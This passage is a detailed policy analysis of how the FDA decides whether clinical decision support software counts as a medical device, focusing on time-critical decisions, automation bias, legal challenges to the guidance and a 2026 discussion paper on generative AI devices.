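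The FDA defines the level of automation even less clearly, so companies know that it affects the agency's decisions, but not how much. The FDA offers no scale like the ten levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed, and it does not cite the level of automation as the reason for the outcome in any of its examples.

The factor may add little at the upper end of such a scale, because software that reorders a queue by itself is not giving a professional a recommendation and so already has trouble meeting Criterion 3. The factor could matter more for tools that only advise. A program might list three possible urgency ratings with reasons for each, highlight one of them, or fill in a rating for the nurse to confirm with a click. All three designs leave the decision to the nurse, but a filled-in rating is the easiest to accept without reading it. If the FDA wants to limit automation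 bias, it has reason to be stricter with that design, though it has not committed to doing so.

### When software gives a single answer

Criteria 3 and 4 are both meant to keep the decision with the clinician, but Criterion 3 concerns the form of the advice, while Criterion 4 concerns whether the clinician can check it. Under Criterion 3, the FDA accepts software that informs or influences a professional's judgement but not software that replaces or directs it. A list of options meets this criterion, whether ranked or not, but a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive does not.

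A tool can fail Criterion 3 or Criterion 4 without failing the other. The mammography tool gives options but doesn't explain them, so it fails only Criterion 4. A program could recommend a single drug, with a full explanation, to a doctor who has days to decide, and fail only Criterion 3.

For urgent tools that give a single answer, the FDA often writes that the software "does not meet Criterion 3 or 4" without matching each reason to a criterion. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) do so in their slides for the March meeting, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Giving a specific answer is a problem under Criterion 3, and urgency is now a problem only under Criterion 4. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to urgency from its discussion of Criterion 3.

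Sometimes only one treatment makes sense, and requiring software to list poor alternatives would make its advice worse. The FDA therefore uses enforcement discretion for software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The policy also covers software that gives a single risk score, if a single score is clinically appropriate.

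Such software is still a device. Covington stresses that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and has only chosen not to enforce the requirements. In practice this may feel the same as being exempt, but it is less secure because the FDA can end its discretion by revising its policy. Software that meets all four criteria is protected by the statute.

Neither Covington nor the National Law Review, a legal news site, could find an explanation of how the FDA will judge that only one option is clinically appropriate. The closest thing to a standard is an example in which software may present one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the example gives no figure. If a program put the chance of a viral illness at 97 per cent and the chance of a heart attack at 3 per cent, the heart attack would be improbable, but few doctors would want the program to leave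 it out. The harm from missing an alternative seems to matter as much as its probability.

This discretion applies only when the software meets all the other criteria, so it doesn't cover a tool that fails Criterion 4. That excludes programs for urgent decisions, even when one treatment is clearly right.

### The test in paired examples

In several examples, the FDA describes a program it would leave alone and then changes a detail that brings the program under its oversight. The table includes three such pairs, with the criteria Faruq and Deoras give for them, and three tools that fail for other combinations of reasons.

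| Software | Result | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts long-term risk of heart attack and similar events | Enforcement discretion | 3 |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device under oversight | 4 |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Enforcement discretion | 3 |
| Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Device under oversight | 4 |
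| Estimates risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion | 3 |
| Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Device under oversight | 4 |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device under oversight | 3 and 4 |
| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre | Device under oversight | 3 and 4 |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without adequate explanation | Device under oversight | 4 |

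For the 24-hour, injury and surgery versions, the slides name only the criterion that rules out discretion. These versions presumably fail Criterion 3 as well, since they also give a single output.

The two cardiovascular programs come closest to a controlled comparison. Both give the professional a risk based on the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart, and the maker could explain both equally well. They differ only in the period the risk covers. When the risk is high over the coming years, a doctor has time to look up the study behind the estimate, repeat the blood pressure reading and discuss tablets at the next appointment. But a doctor who learns that the patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow has to decide now whether to send for an ambulance.

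The two back-pain examples differ in the patient's condition as well as the timing. The first program assigns each patient with long-standing pain to one pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, based on their history, the duration of symptoms and the recorded findings. A clinician has time to disagree, and a mistaken referral will probably delay the right care by some weeks. The second program advises on pain after an injury or in another emergency, when immediate treatment may be necessary. A wrong pathway could leave someone walking around with an unstable fracture. The FDA writes that immediate intervention "may be required", so software can fail the test for independent review even if most of the patients it covers have only a strained muscle.

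The two transplant examples also differ in their data. The first program supports planning and a conversation with the patient before the operation, while the second uses near real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care. The slides list only Criterion 4 as the reason the second program fails, although a stream of measurements looks much like a pattern that would also fail Criterion 1.

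The sepsis alarm uses medical information from the patient's record to detect a life-threatening condition and alert a professional. It gives a specific diagnostic output, which is a problem under Criterion 3, and it supports a time-critical decision, which is a problem under Criterion 4. Replacing the word "sepsis" with a ranked list of possible causes and the evidence for each might solve the first problem, but the second would remain because the decision would still be urgent. Software that raises an alert can still be non-device, such as a program that reminds a doctor to order a routine blood test for a patient with diabetes.

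In the stroke example, the software takes a radiologist's reported findings from the brain scan and other information that a professional collected on admission, and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre for treatment. Two professionals have contributed to the input, but that does not help the doctor judge the output, because nobody has yet checked whether transfer is right for this patient. The FDA counts the software's indication as a specific, time-critical output or directive.

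None of the examples is a tool that suggests one of the five urgency levels in an emergency department. Software like that in the opening example would probably meet Criteria 1 and 2, since it uses the patient's age, complaint and a single set of vital signs. It might not meet Criterion 3, because it suggests a single level, such as level 4. It would very likely fail Criterion 4, because the nurse has only a minute or two to decide and could leave a patient who is having a heart attack in the waiting room. The maker might object that most triage patients are not in danger, but the same is true of most patients with back injuries.

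### What passing and failing mean

Criterion 4 depends on whether the maker intends the software for the purpose of "enabling" a professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The statute does not require the professional to do this review or the hospital to make sure that anyone does.

The kidney-failure software has the same legal status whether a hospital's doctors read how each patient's details match the guideline or click on the first option and move on. Likewise, a sepsis alarm does not become non-device decision support when a hospital has two doctors check every alarm before anyone acts on it, because the maker still intends it for a time-critical decision.

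Software that passes Criterion 4 gives a clinician the chance to catch an error, but people often don't use that chance. For example, the medical students in the prescribing experiment checked less when they had alerts, even when they had no deadline.

Because the FDA emphasizes intent, much also depends on how the maker describes the product. A company might describe a risk score as an aid to planning care over the coming month, and nurses might then use it to decide whom to see first tonight. The FDA's examples do not cover such a case. The agency can look beyond the label to some extent by asking for usability tests, but those tests examine how well people understand the software in its intended use.

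Software that passes all four criteria falls outside the FDA's ordinary authority over devices, so the agency does not assess its accuracy before hospitals use it. But the exclusion does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for class III, the category for the highest-risk devices. Under the statute on govinfo, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, can also bring other decision support software back under the device rules. To do so, the Secretary must find that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, publish the evidence with a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment before making the order final.

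In making that finding, the Secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software did not work as intended, how far the maker intends it to support a professional's judgement, and who will use it and where. The Secretary must also consider whether the professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the recommendation. This factor reflects conditions in a working department more closely than Criterion 4 does, because a nurse with eleven people waiting may have all the information but lack a reasonable opportunity to use it.

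Software that fails a criterion remains a device, and its maker must meet the requirements for that kind of device unless the FDA chooses not to enforce them. Failing a criterion does not ban the software or show that it is unsafe, and failing Criterion 4 does not oblige the maker to add a human check. If a sepsis alarm fails because nurses have no time to review its output, its status as a device does not give them more time, but it does allow the FDA to ask how often the alarm is wrong.

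## Why does urgency count in the FDA's test, and is that justified?

The FDA counts urgency because a clinician who must act at once has no time to examine the basis for a recommendation, and Congress exempted software from regulation only if its maker intends clinicians to be able to examine that basis. This reasoning holds for most emergencies. The agency also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, which is plausible but much less certain. Critics have attacked the policy since 2022, mostly arguing that Congress never mentioned time and that regulation will keep useful software from doctors.

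### From seriousness to urgency

The FDA's early drafts dealt more with risk than with time. After the FDA issued the first draft in 2017, an industry coalition accused it of abandoning an international consensus on how to rank software by risk, according to RAPS's *Industry Raises Concerns With FDA Draft Guidance*. Another group, Health IT Now, thought the draft already took the risk-based approach that Congress wanted. The FDA issued a second draft in September 2019, and Citeline's *Industry Optimistic About Second CDS Draft Guidance* reported that companies were delighted.

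The second draft used a 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The framework sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software contributes to the decision. Software can inform a decision, drive it by guiding the next step in care, or treat or diagnose the patient itself.

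| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Triage counts as driving a decision, so software that rates possible heart attacks would be in category III. Under the 2019 draft, only software that informed a decision could be non-device decision support, so the tool that gave the woman with the heart attack a level 4 would probably have been a device even then. But software that informed a decision could go unregulated, even for a critical condition, if the clinician could review its basis.

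Seriousness and urgency often go together, but not always. Cancer is a critical condition in this framework, yet an oncologist usually has days to compare treatments.

In September 2022 the FDA published its final guidance without the framework. Medmarc, an insurer, says in *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance* that the agency dropped it in response to comments on the draft. The FDA instead set new conditions for Criterion 3, which the law firm Ropes & Gray describes in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). One condition was that the maker must not intend the software to support time-critical decisions. Another law firm, Akin Gump, concluded in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* that the exemption had become significantly narrower. Enzyme, a software vendor, thought the agency's new concern about time faintly resembled the old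 scale of non-serious, serious and critical conditions.

The FDA justified the change by pointing to automation bias. According to Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a consultancy's transcript of the 2022 text, the agency gave two reasons to expect this bias. People may accept a single answer without considering other information, and in an emergency they have too little time to consider it. The agency concluded that software for urgent decisions directs clinicians rather than supporting them, and so fails Criterion 3.

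The same text also had a rule about time under Criterion 4, in almost the same words the FDA uses today. Urgent software therefore failed both Criterion 3, because it took over the clinician's judgement, and Criterion 4, because the clinician could not check it.

### What changed in 2026

| Version | Where urgency appeared | Software that gives a recommendation for an urgent decision |
|---|---|---|
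| 2019 draft | Only indirectly, through the seriousness of the condition | Could be non-device if it informed the decision and the clinician could review its basis |
| September 2022 | Criteria 3 and 4 | Device |
| 6 January 2026 | Criterion 4, with leftover wording under Criterion 3 | Device |
| 29 January 2026 | Criterion 4, though some examples still cite both criteria together | Device |

Urgent software already failed Criterion 4 before the FDA's 2026 revision, although lawyers often describe the revision as moving urgency there from Criterion 3. The FDA moved only its explanation, which consists of the passage on automation bias and the sentence in which the agency says it considers the level of automation and the time-critical nature of the decision.

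Law firms disagree about how much this matters. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says the FDA is retreating from both factors, which lets more software avoid device status. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* takes a middle view, saying that makers have more flexibility but that urgency still makes their software more likely to be a device. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the agency may have stopped considering urgency under Criterion 3, although its examples suggest otherwise. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software has not changed.

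Covington is right about urgent software. A product has to meet all four criteria, so failing one has the same result as failing two. A company that read only the new discussion of Criterion 3 could easily get this wrong.

The revision did change how the FDA treats software that is not urgent. In 2022, the FDA held that any risk score for a specific disease was a specific output, which failed Criterion 3. It therefore treated a program that estimated someone's long-term risk of a heart attack the same as one that estimated the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA still oversees the 24-hour program but no longer oversees the long-term one. So urgency now decides more cases, even though the agency relaxed its policy overall.

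The FDA also deleted its warning that people accept a single answer too readily. Urgency is now the only circumstance the FDA names as increasing automation bias, so it matters more whether that claim is true.

### The statute does not mention time

The CDS Coalition, an industry group formed in 2012, argues that the FDA added a condition Congress did not write. Its lawyer, Bradley Merrill Thompson, made this complaint as soon as the 2022 guidance came out, according to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. In February 2023 the coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance and propose a new version. MedTech Dive reports that the coalition wanted the agency to make clear that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency would not automatically make software a device.

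The FDA took almost two years to answer the petition. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) reports that the agency denied it on 17 January 2025, three days before a change of president. The FDA said its reading followed the statute's plain language and gave meaning to each word Congress chose. For example, Congress wrote "recommendations" in the plural, which in the FDA's view shows that software that gives a single answer doesn't qualify.

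That argument doesn't explain why urgency counts, because a list of five options can be just as urgent as a single instruction. The FDA had given a more relevant answer a few weeks earlier, in frequently asked questions dated 20 December 2024. According to Medmarc's summary in *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, software for time-critical decisions is a device because a physician may not have time to evaluate the information behind its recommendation.

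The coalition had the better argument about Criterion 3, which covers software that supports or provides recommendations. A recommendation doesn't become an order just because there is little time to consider it. For example, a senior doctor can suggest a drug during a cardiac arrest without ordering it.

Criterion 4 gives the FDA a much stronger basis for considering urgency, because it requires the maker to intend the software to enable independent review. Suppose a company knows that its users will have 90 seconds to decide, but supplies an explanation that takes ten minutes to read. It can hardly claim to intend that users review the basis for the software's recommendation. Congress didn't need to mention time for this to follow, just as it didn't need to say that the explanation must be in a language the clinician can read.

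The coalition's side could still point out that the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring excluded software back under the device rules. In deciding whether to do so, the Secretary considers, among other factors, whether the professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for a recommendation. This suggests that Congress expected some software to meet all four criteria even though clinicians lacked that opportunity. Congress also gave the government a formal procedure for regulating such software. On this reading, the FDA has used non-binding guidance to reach the same result without the procedure.

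The best reply is that the two provisions cover different situations. Criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends, so it would cover software meant for emergencies from the start. The Secretary can consider the conditions in which people use the software, and that power would cover a planning tool that hospitals end up using in emergencies. This reply is persuasive, but a judge could reject it, because since a 2024 Supreme Court decision US courts interpret such statutes without deferring to the agency's reading.

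A year after the denial, the FDA changed some of the positions it had defended. National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026), written by lawyers at Thompson's firm, calls this ironic. It also points out that the FDA issued the new version without first inviting comments, which could help anyone challenging it. The coalition had complained in 2023 that the FDA's final guidance departed too far from the draft the public had commented on.

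### Nobody has defined "time-critical"

A company can't easily comply with a rule whose boundary is unclear. Covington notes that the FDA left open the questions companies had asked about the term since 2022. Medmarc says the FDA has begun to rely on the guidance in enforcement, and warns that the guidance's unclear criteria could lead to enforcement against products already on the market.

MedTech Dive reports that some organizations found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful, including Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in heart tracings. But both work on products that are clearly devices under the guidance. The uncertainty mostly affects companies whose software supports decisions that clinicians make over several hours.

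In the FDA's defence, no fixed number of minutes would suit every tool. A nurse can check a single blood test in seconds, while a ranked list of cancer drugs may take an hour to assess. But the agency could define "time-critical" by comparing the time a review takes with the time available. Suppose nurses typically need four minutes to find out why a program flagged a patient and decide whether they agree. The decision would be time-critical if they had to act within two minutes, but not if they could safely wait an hour.

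Usability tests could measure the first figure, and experienced clinicians could estimate the second. Companies would also have a reason to write explanations that people can check quickly. Companies could exaggerate how quickly people can check them, so the FDA would have to require tests with planted errors.

### Free speech and the doctor's advice

Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering at the University of Florida, petitioned the FDA on her own behalf in July 2023, objecting to its guidance on constitutional grounds. FDAnews' *Petitioner Says FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment* reports her argument that the guidance prevents physicians from fully disclosing critical health information, because doctors can't tell patients what they can't learn from the software. She regards this as a content-based restriction on professional speech, which the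 First Amendment protects against. In an article excerpted by Reason, she adds that strong health laws normally protect what doctors may consider when advising a patient, so such disputes have rarely raised constitutional questions.

Urgent care illustrates her concern. Suppose a man has had a stroke, and his daughter must decide within minutes whether to agree to a drug that dissolves clots but can cause bleeding in the brain. Software could estimate the risks of giving and withholding the drug for a patient of his age and condition. Because the decision is urgent, the FDA's test treats the software as a device. If its maker decides that authorisation isn't worth the cost, the doctor can give the daughter only general figures.

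The FDA denied Evans's petition on the same day as the coalition's. According to Ropes & Gray, the agency answered that the outputs of decision support software are not speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the guidance would survive constitutional scrutiny even if they were.

The guidance affects which products a company can sell without meeting the device requirements. The stroke doctor remains free to discuss any risk estimate with the family. Many medical products, including blood tests and scanners, produce information, and if that protected them from regulation, the FDA could hardly require a test to be accurate. The daughter also has an interest in the estimate being right, but she can't check it, and neither can the doctor in the minutes available.

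Evans is still right that regulating a product can reduce what doctors know. But the example shows a drawback of regulation that would exist whether or not software outputs count as speech, so it is better to weigh that drawback directly against the benefits.

### Could regulation keep good tools out of urgent care?

Al-Faruque (2023), in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, reports that the coalition claims the policy would harm patients by discouraging innovation. This concern is greatest in urgent care, where a good tool can save the most time. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice, so a rule about urgency affects a large part of medicine.

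Small developers may feel the burden most. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) notes that many of these tools come from health care practices trying to make the most of their clinical resources. It asks whether developers whose tools count as devices would have to comply with every device regulation and pay user fees.

The rule may also encourage companies to make their software less helpful. The FDA's frequently asked questions exempt software that only retrieves information, such as laboratory results and medical history, even when the decision is urgent. A company could avoid regulation by showing a triage nurse a patient's last six test results and leaving out the rating. The nurse would have no rating to over-rely on, but would have to interpret the results in the same minute or two. If the rating was usually right, patients might be worse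 off without it.

When it denied the coalition's petition, the FDA replied that "innovation is meaningless if there is no assurance" that the new products are safe and effective. That is too strong, because an untested tool may turn out to work well. But the first version of the Epic sepsis model shows that hospitals can't count on busy staff to discover that a tool is bad, which is why the agency worries.

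Neither side has shown whether the rule prevents more harm by stopping bad tools than it causes by delaying or deterring good ones. That would require estimating how many tools of each kind it affects and comparing the effects on patients. For example, a two-year delay to a tool that prevents 20 deaths a year would lead to 40 deaths, as many as a poor tool would cause if it led to five avoidable deaths a year for eight years. The balance depends on how long authorisation takes and whether the FDA's review detects the kind of failure that the Epic model had.

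### Does the argument need automation bias?

Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article, which Cummings published in 2004, before smartphones were common. The article's age matters less than Cummings's not having tested on clinicians whether urgency makes the bias worse. She also argued only that urgency can have this effect, while the FDA writes that in urgent situations "automation bias increases".

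Later experiments only partly support the FDA's claim. Under time pressure, laypeople followed bad recommendations more often, but pathology experts did not abandon correct answers more often. The claim could well be true of triage nurses, but nobody has established it.

A weaker claim is that people with less time can review less. This is nearly self-evident, because reading an explanation and comparing it with the patient both take time. It is also consistent with the literature-search experiment, where searching helped participants less when they felt hurried.

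Automation bias and a lack of time for review can occur separately. For example, a nurse who distrusts the triage software but has only 30 seconds for each patient can't review the basis for a rating, despite showing no automation bias. Another nurse might have an hour to consider a suggested treatment plan but approve it without reading the explanation, and so over-rely on software that was easy to review. Criterion 4 excludes only the first program from non-device status, because the criterion depends on whether the maker intends to make review possible.

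The legal argument therefore needs only the weaker claim, that clinicians in many emergencies don't have enough time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. Congress excluded software whose maker intends clinicians to be able to do that review, and a maker can't intend this for emergencies that leave too little time for it. This argument would be just as strong if urgency had no effect on automation bias, so the FDA would lose little by deleting the disputed sentence and relying on the shortage of time alone.

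The weaker claim also supports regulation as a matter of policy. The less time clinicians have to catch errors, the more their patients depend on the software being right, so it makes sense for someone outside the company that makes it to check its accuracy before clinicians use it.

But this argument doesn't justify excluding every tool for urgent decisions. The FDA says only that a professional is "unlikely" to have sufficient time, which supports a presumption that companies can rebut. The reason for the rule doesn't apply when a nurse can check the basis for a recommendation in time, as with the low blood sugar reading.

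The rule also overlooks time pressure that comes from workload rather than from the patient's condition. A doctor choosing blood-pressure tablets could safely take a week, but may have only a ten-minute appointment and spend 30 seconds of it reading the software's explanation. The software can still meet Criterion 4, because its maker does not decide how many patients the clinic books.

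## How are urgent tools regulated once they count as medical devices?

Once urgent software counts as a medical device, the FDA can require its maker to show that it works, restrict what it does and dictate much of its labelling. These powers don't give clinicians more time to check an output. For two kinds of urgent tool, the FDA has instead addressed over-reliance by defining the product narrowly, so that clinicians are supposed to exercise their own judgement before or alongside the software.

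### What device status requires

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from class I (lowest risk) to class III (highest). Makers of devices in every class have basic duties, such as labelling their products truthfully and reporting deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Class II devices usually also have special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. These can include tests the maker has to run and information the label has to disclose.

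Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. More than 96 per cent of AI-enabled devices took this route, according to an American Hospital Association figure reported in the trade magazine 24x7. If a low- or moderate-risk product is new and has no equivalent, its maker files a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own controls, and later makers can compare their products with the first one. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

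In a 510(k) review, the FDA mostly checks whether a new product performs like an older one, so the first product of its type strongly influences the standard for later ones. This also helps explain why so few authorised AI devices have been tested in trials that measure patient outcomes.

### Stroke alerts and the normal reading

In February 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, a stroke tool from Viz.ai. ContaCT checks CT angiograms, scans of the brain's blood vessels, for a blocked large artery. If it detects a possible blockage, it alerts a stroke specialist by phone while the scan goes through the hospital's usual reading. The FDA's decision created a class II device type called radiological computer aided triage and notification software, under 21 CFR 892.2080.

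The regulation limits over-reliance mainly through its definition of the device. The software may tell clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not mark or highlight a place on the original image or remove any case from the reading queue. It has to work in parallel with standard care, which "remains the default option for all cases". A scan that triggers no alert should still get the reading it would have had without the software.

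ContaCT's intended use also limits how the specialist who receives the alert may use it. The phone shows a compressed preview, which is for information only. The specialist has to look at the full images on a diagnostic screen and evaluate the patient before deciding on care, and should not rely on the software to make or confirm a diagnosis.

In the maker's test on 300 scans, ContaCT had a sensitivity of about 88 per cent and a specificity of about 90 per cent. The company also found that its alerts reached a specialist about 50 minutes earlier on average than the usual route did. If a hospital ran 1,000 of these scans and 100 showed a blocked artery, the software would send about 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones, so a specialist who treated an alert as a diagnosis would be wrong about half the time.

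The other 12 patients depend on the normal reading. If radiologists find 95 per cent of blockages on their own, they will probably miss one of the 12 at most. But if they come to expect an alert for every real stroke, and so find only 75 per cent of the blockages without one, they will miss three. Keeping the normal reading in place protects patients only as long as radiologists read as carefully as they did before.

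The special controls for triage software require the maker to test the algorithm by itself and show that it provides effective triage, for example by getting urgent scans reviewed sooner. The label has to describe the training users need, the situations in which the software may fail, and the test results with their statistical uncertainty. But the controls don't require the maker to test whether radiologists miss more on scans that the software left unflagged. The FDA does ask for evidence that readers perform better with software that marks suspicious areas on an image, which belongs to other device types. It doesn't ask for this from triage tools because they supposedly don't affect how radiologists read scans, an assumption makers don't have to test.

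The definition also does nothing about the longer wait an unflagged scan can face when others move ahead of it in the queue.

### A sepsis score for patients already under suspicion

The FDA handled over-reliance differently in April 2024, when it granted a De Novo request for Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The software uses up to 22 items from the patient's record, including vital signs and blood tests, to score the patient's risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. It then places the patient in one of four risk categories.

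The intended use covers adults in an emergency department or hospital who are already suspected of having sepsis and have had a blood culture ordered. Clinicians are meant to combine the score with other laboratory findings and their own assessment, rather than rely on it alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis.

This design makes omission errors less likely than a background alarm does. If a confused old man with a normal temperature has no score, a nurse has no reason to be reassured, because the software isn't intended to screen patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. That also means it won't help identify him if he has sepsis. Clinicians see the score after forming a first view, and physicians seem to defer to AI less when they do.

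A low score could still cause a commission error if a doctor drops a correct suspicion because of it. The labelling addresses this only with a sentence warning against using the score alone. The FDA's limits bind the company that sells the software, but the hospital decides whether anyone has time to do the assessment that the labelling relies on.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

ContaCT and the ImmunoScore each do one narrow task. Generative AI, which produces text, images or audio, is harder to confine because people can ask it almost anything and get different answers to similar questions. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate devices that use this technology. The paper says that it is not draft or final guidance and proposes no policy change. It also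 leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses.

The paper suggests judging a device's risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, from giving non-directive information, to directing someone's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. A score for a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event is non-directive information, so it sits at the low end of the first axis. The table shows three of the paper's other examples, as described by Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) and MedTech Dive.

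| Software | What it does | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a person with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department | Directs action | Severe harm |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Less harm than in the stroke example |
| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Acts autonomously | Severe harm |

The chest-pain software ranks high because a person may stay at home and die, even though the software only provides words. The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" or "should". Telling users to talk to their doctor does not necessarily make the output less directive. A conversation can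 also begin with general information and move on to instructions, so the FDA is considering how to judge the whole exchange.

The paper counts both under-triage and over-triage as errors in tools that tell people how urgently to seek care. Software that sends everyone to the emergency department would never under-triage a heart attack, but it would fill the waiting room, and people would gradually learn to ignore it.

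The FDA's new paper overlaps with the test for independent review without changing it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether users know enough to evaluate an output, which the agency calls consistent with the statute's independent-review criterion. A patient usually knows less than a doctor, and a general practitioner may know less than a specialist. If users can't independently review the output of decision-support software, that helps make the software a device, whereas under the approach in the new paper it would affect how much evidence a device's maker has to produce.

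It is still unclear how much evidence the FDA will require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not match regions of its grid to levels of testing or to the three device classes, and warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

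Innolitics cites a narrow device from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model holds the conversation, while a fixed protocol governs what the device does and a clinician supervises. As with ContaCT, the maker limited the risk by restricting what the software could decide.

### Where does urgency fit on the grid?

Urgency is not a separate axis, and it matters mostly because many of the worst consequences occur in emergencies. The two autonomous examples don't show whether urgency also matters on its own, since a stroke is both more urgent than strep throat and more dangerous to get wrong.

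In another hypothetical pair of programs, one advises an oncologist on next week's dose of a toxic cancer drug, and the other advises a nurse on the dose of adrenaline for a patient whose throat is closing. Both direct a professional's action, and a wrong dose of either drug could kill, so both programs seem to belong in the same place on the grid. But the oncologist has days to check the advice, while the nurse has seconds. Under Criterion 4, that difference in time could decide whether the FDA regulates the software.

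*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with ISO 14971, an international standard for device safety that combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more autonomous, fewer people are in a position to catch its errors, so harm becomes more probable. This reading suggests that urgency should also raise the first score, even when a human formally makes the decision, because a shortage of time also stops people from catching errors.

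The earlier model of when to check advice shows how large the effect could be. Suppose advice is wrong 5 per cent of the time and each undetected error causes 100 units of harm. If a supervising clinician has time to find 80 per cent of the errors, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.2 × 100, or 1 unit per patient. If the clinician has time to find only 30 per cent, it is 0.05 × 0.7 × 100, or 3.5 units. Hurried review therefore leads to three and a half times the expected harm, even though the software and the harm from each undetected error are the same.

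In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks the FDA to fill part of this gap. It wants the consequences axis to reflect the whole route from an output to a clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output and how urgent the situation is. That would be an improvement, but it would work best if the FDA also asked how long the reviewer has, since a reviewer with ten seconds could otherwise count as a safeguard.

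### Where the paper tests for automation bias

The discussion paper proposes testing generative devices somewhat as medical schools test students. A maker would first test the finished product on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, and then confirm its performance in conditions closer to real care. Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements. Automation bias appears in an appendix under one of them, "communication and comprehension", along with health literacy, empathy and coercive language.

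A benchmark is an odd place to test for automation bias, because the bias occurs in the person who reads the output. A benchmark can measure whether software sounds too certain or presses people to agree, and either could encourage over-reliance. But a tired nurse may be least likely to question a wrong answer when it is calm and well worded and comes from software that is usually right.

Under another element, false confidence counts as a safety failure. A separate element covers how quickly the software recognises an emergency as a conversation unfolds and whether it reassures people too readily. For agentic systems, which carry out several steps by themselves, a further element covers whether there are human checkpoints before irreversible actions. These tests could make wrong advice rarer or easier to stop, but they don't measure how often clinicians accept it.

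The second stage could measure that, depending on the method the maker chooses. The paper describes five:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it silently during real care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- having it tested in encounters with trained actors
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective study

In the first two methods, nobody treating a patient acts on the output, so nobody can over-rely on it. The fourth shows whether experts agree with the software when their only task is to judge it, which is a poor guide to what they would do while other patients are waiting. Encounters with actors look more promising for urgent tools. Researchers could give nurses a realistic time limit, have the software suggest a wrong rating for a few of the actors, and count how many errors the nurses caught, without endangering patients. The paper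 does not appear to require anything like this, and says that not every device would need a prospective study.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get such devices authorised, strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the software in one group of patients. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

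For urgent tools, the trade depends on what the maker monitors. In one option from the paper, independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs. They might find that 5 per cent of a triage tool's ratings are wrong. But unless the maker also collected the nurses' own ratings, the reviewers could not tell whether nurses had corrected the wrong ratings or followed them. Monitoring also finds some errors only after they have hurt someone, which matters more when the harm comes within minutes.

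### Who should answer for the errors?

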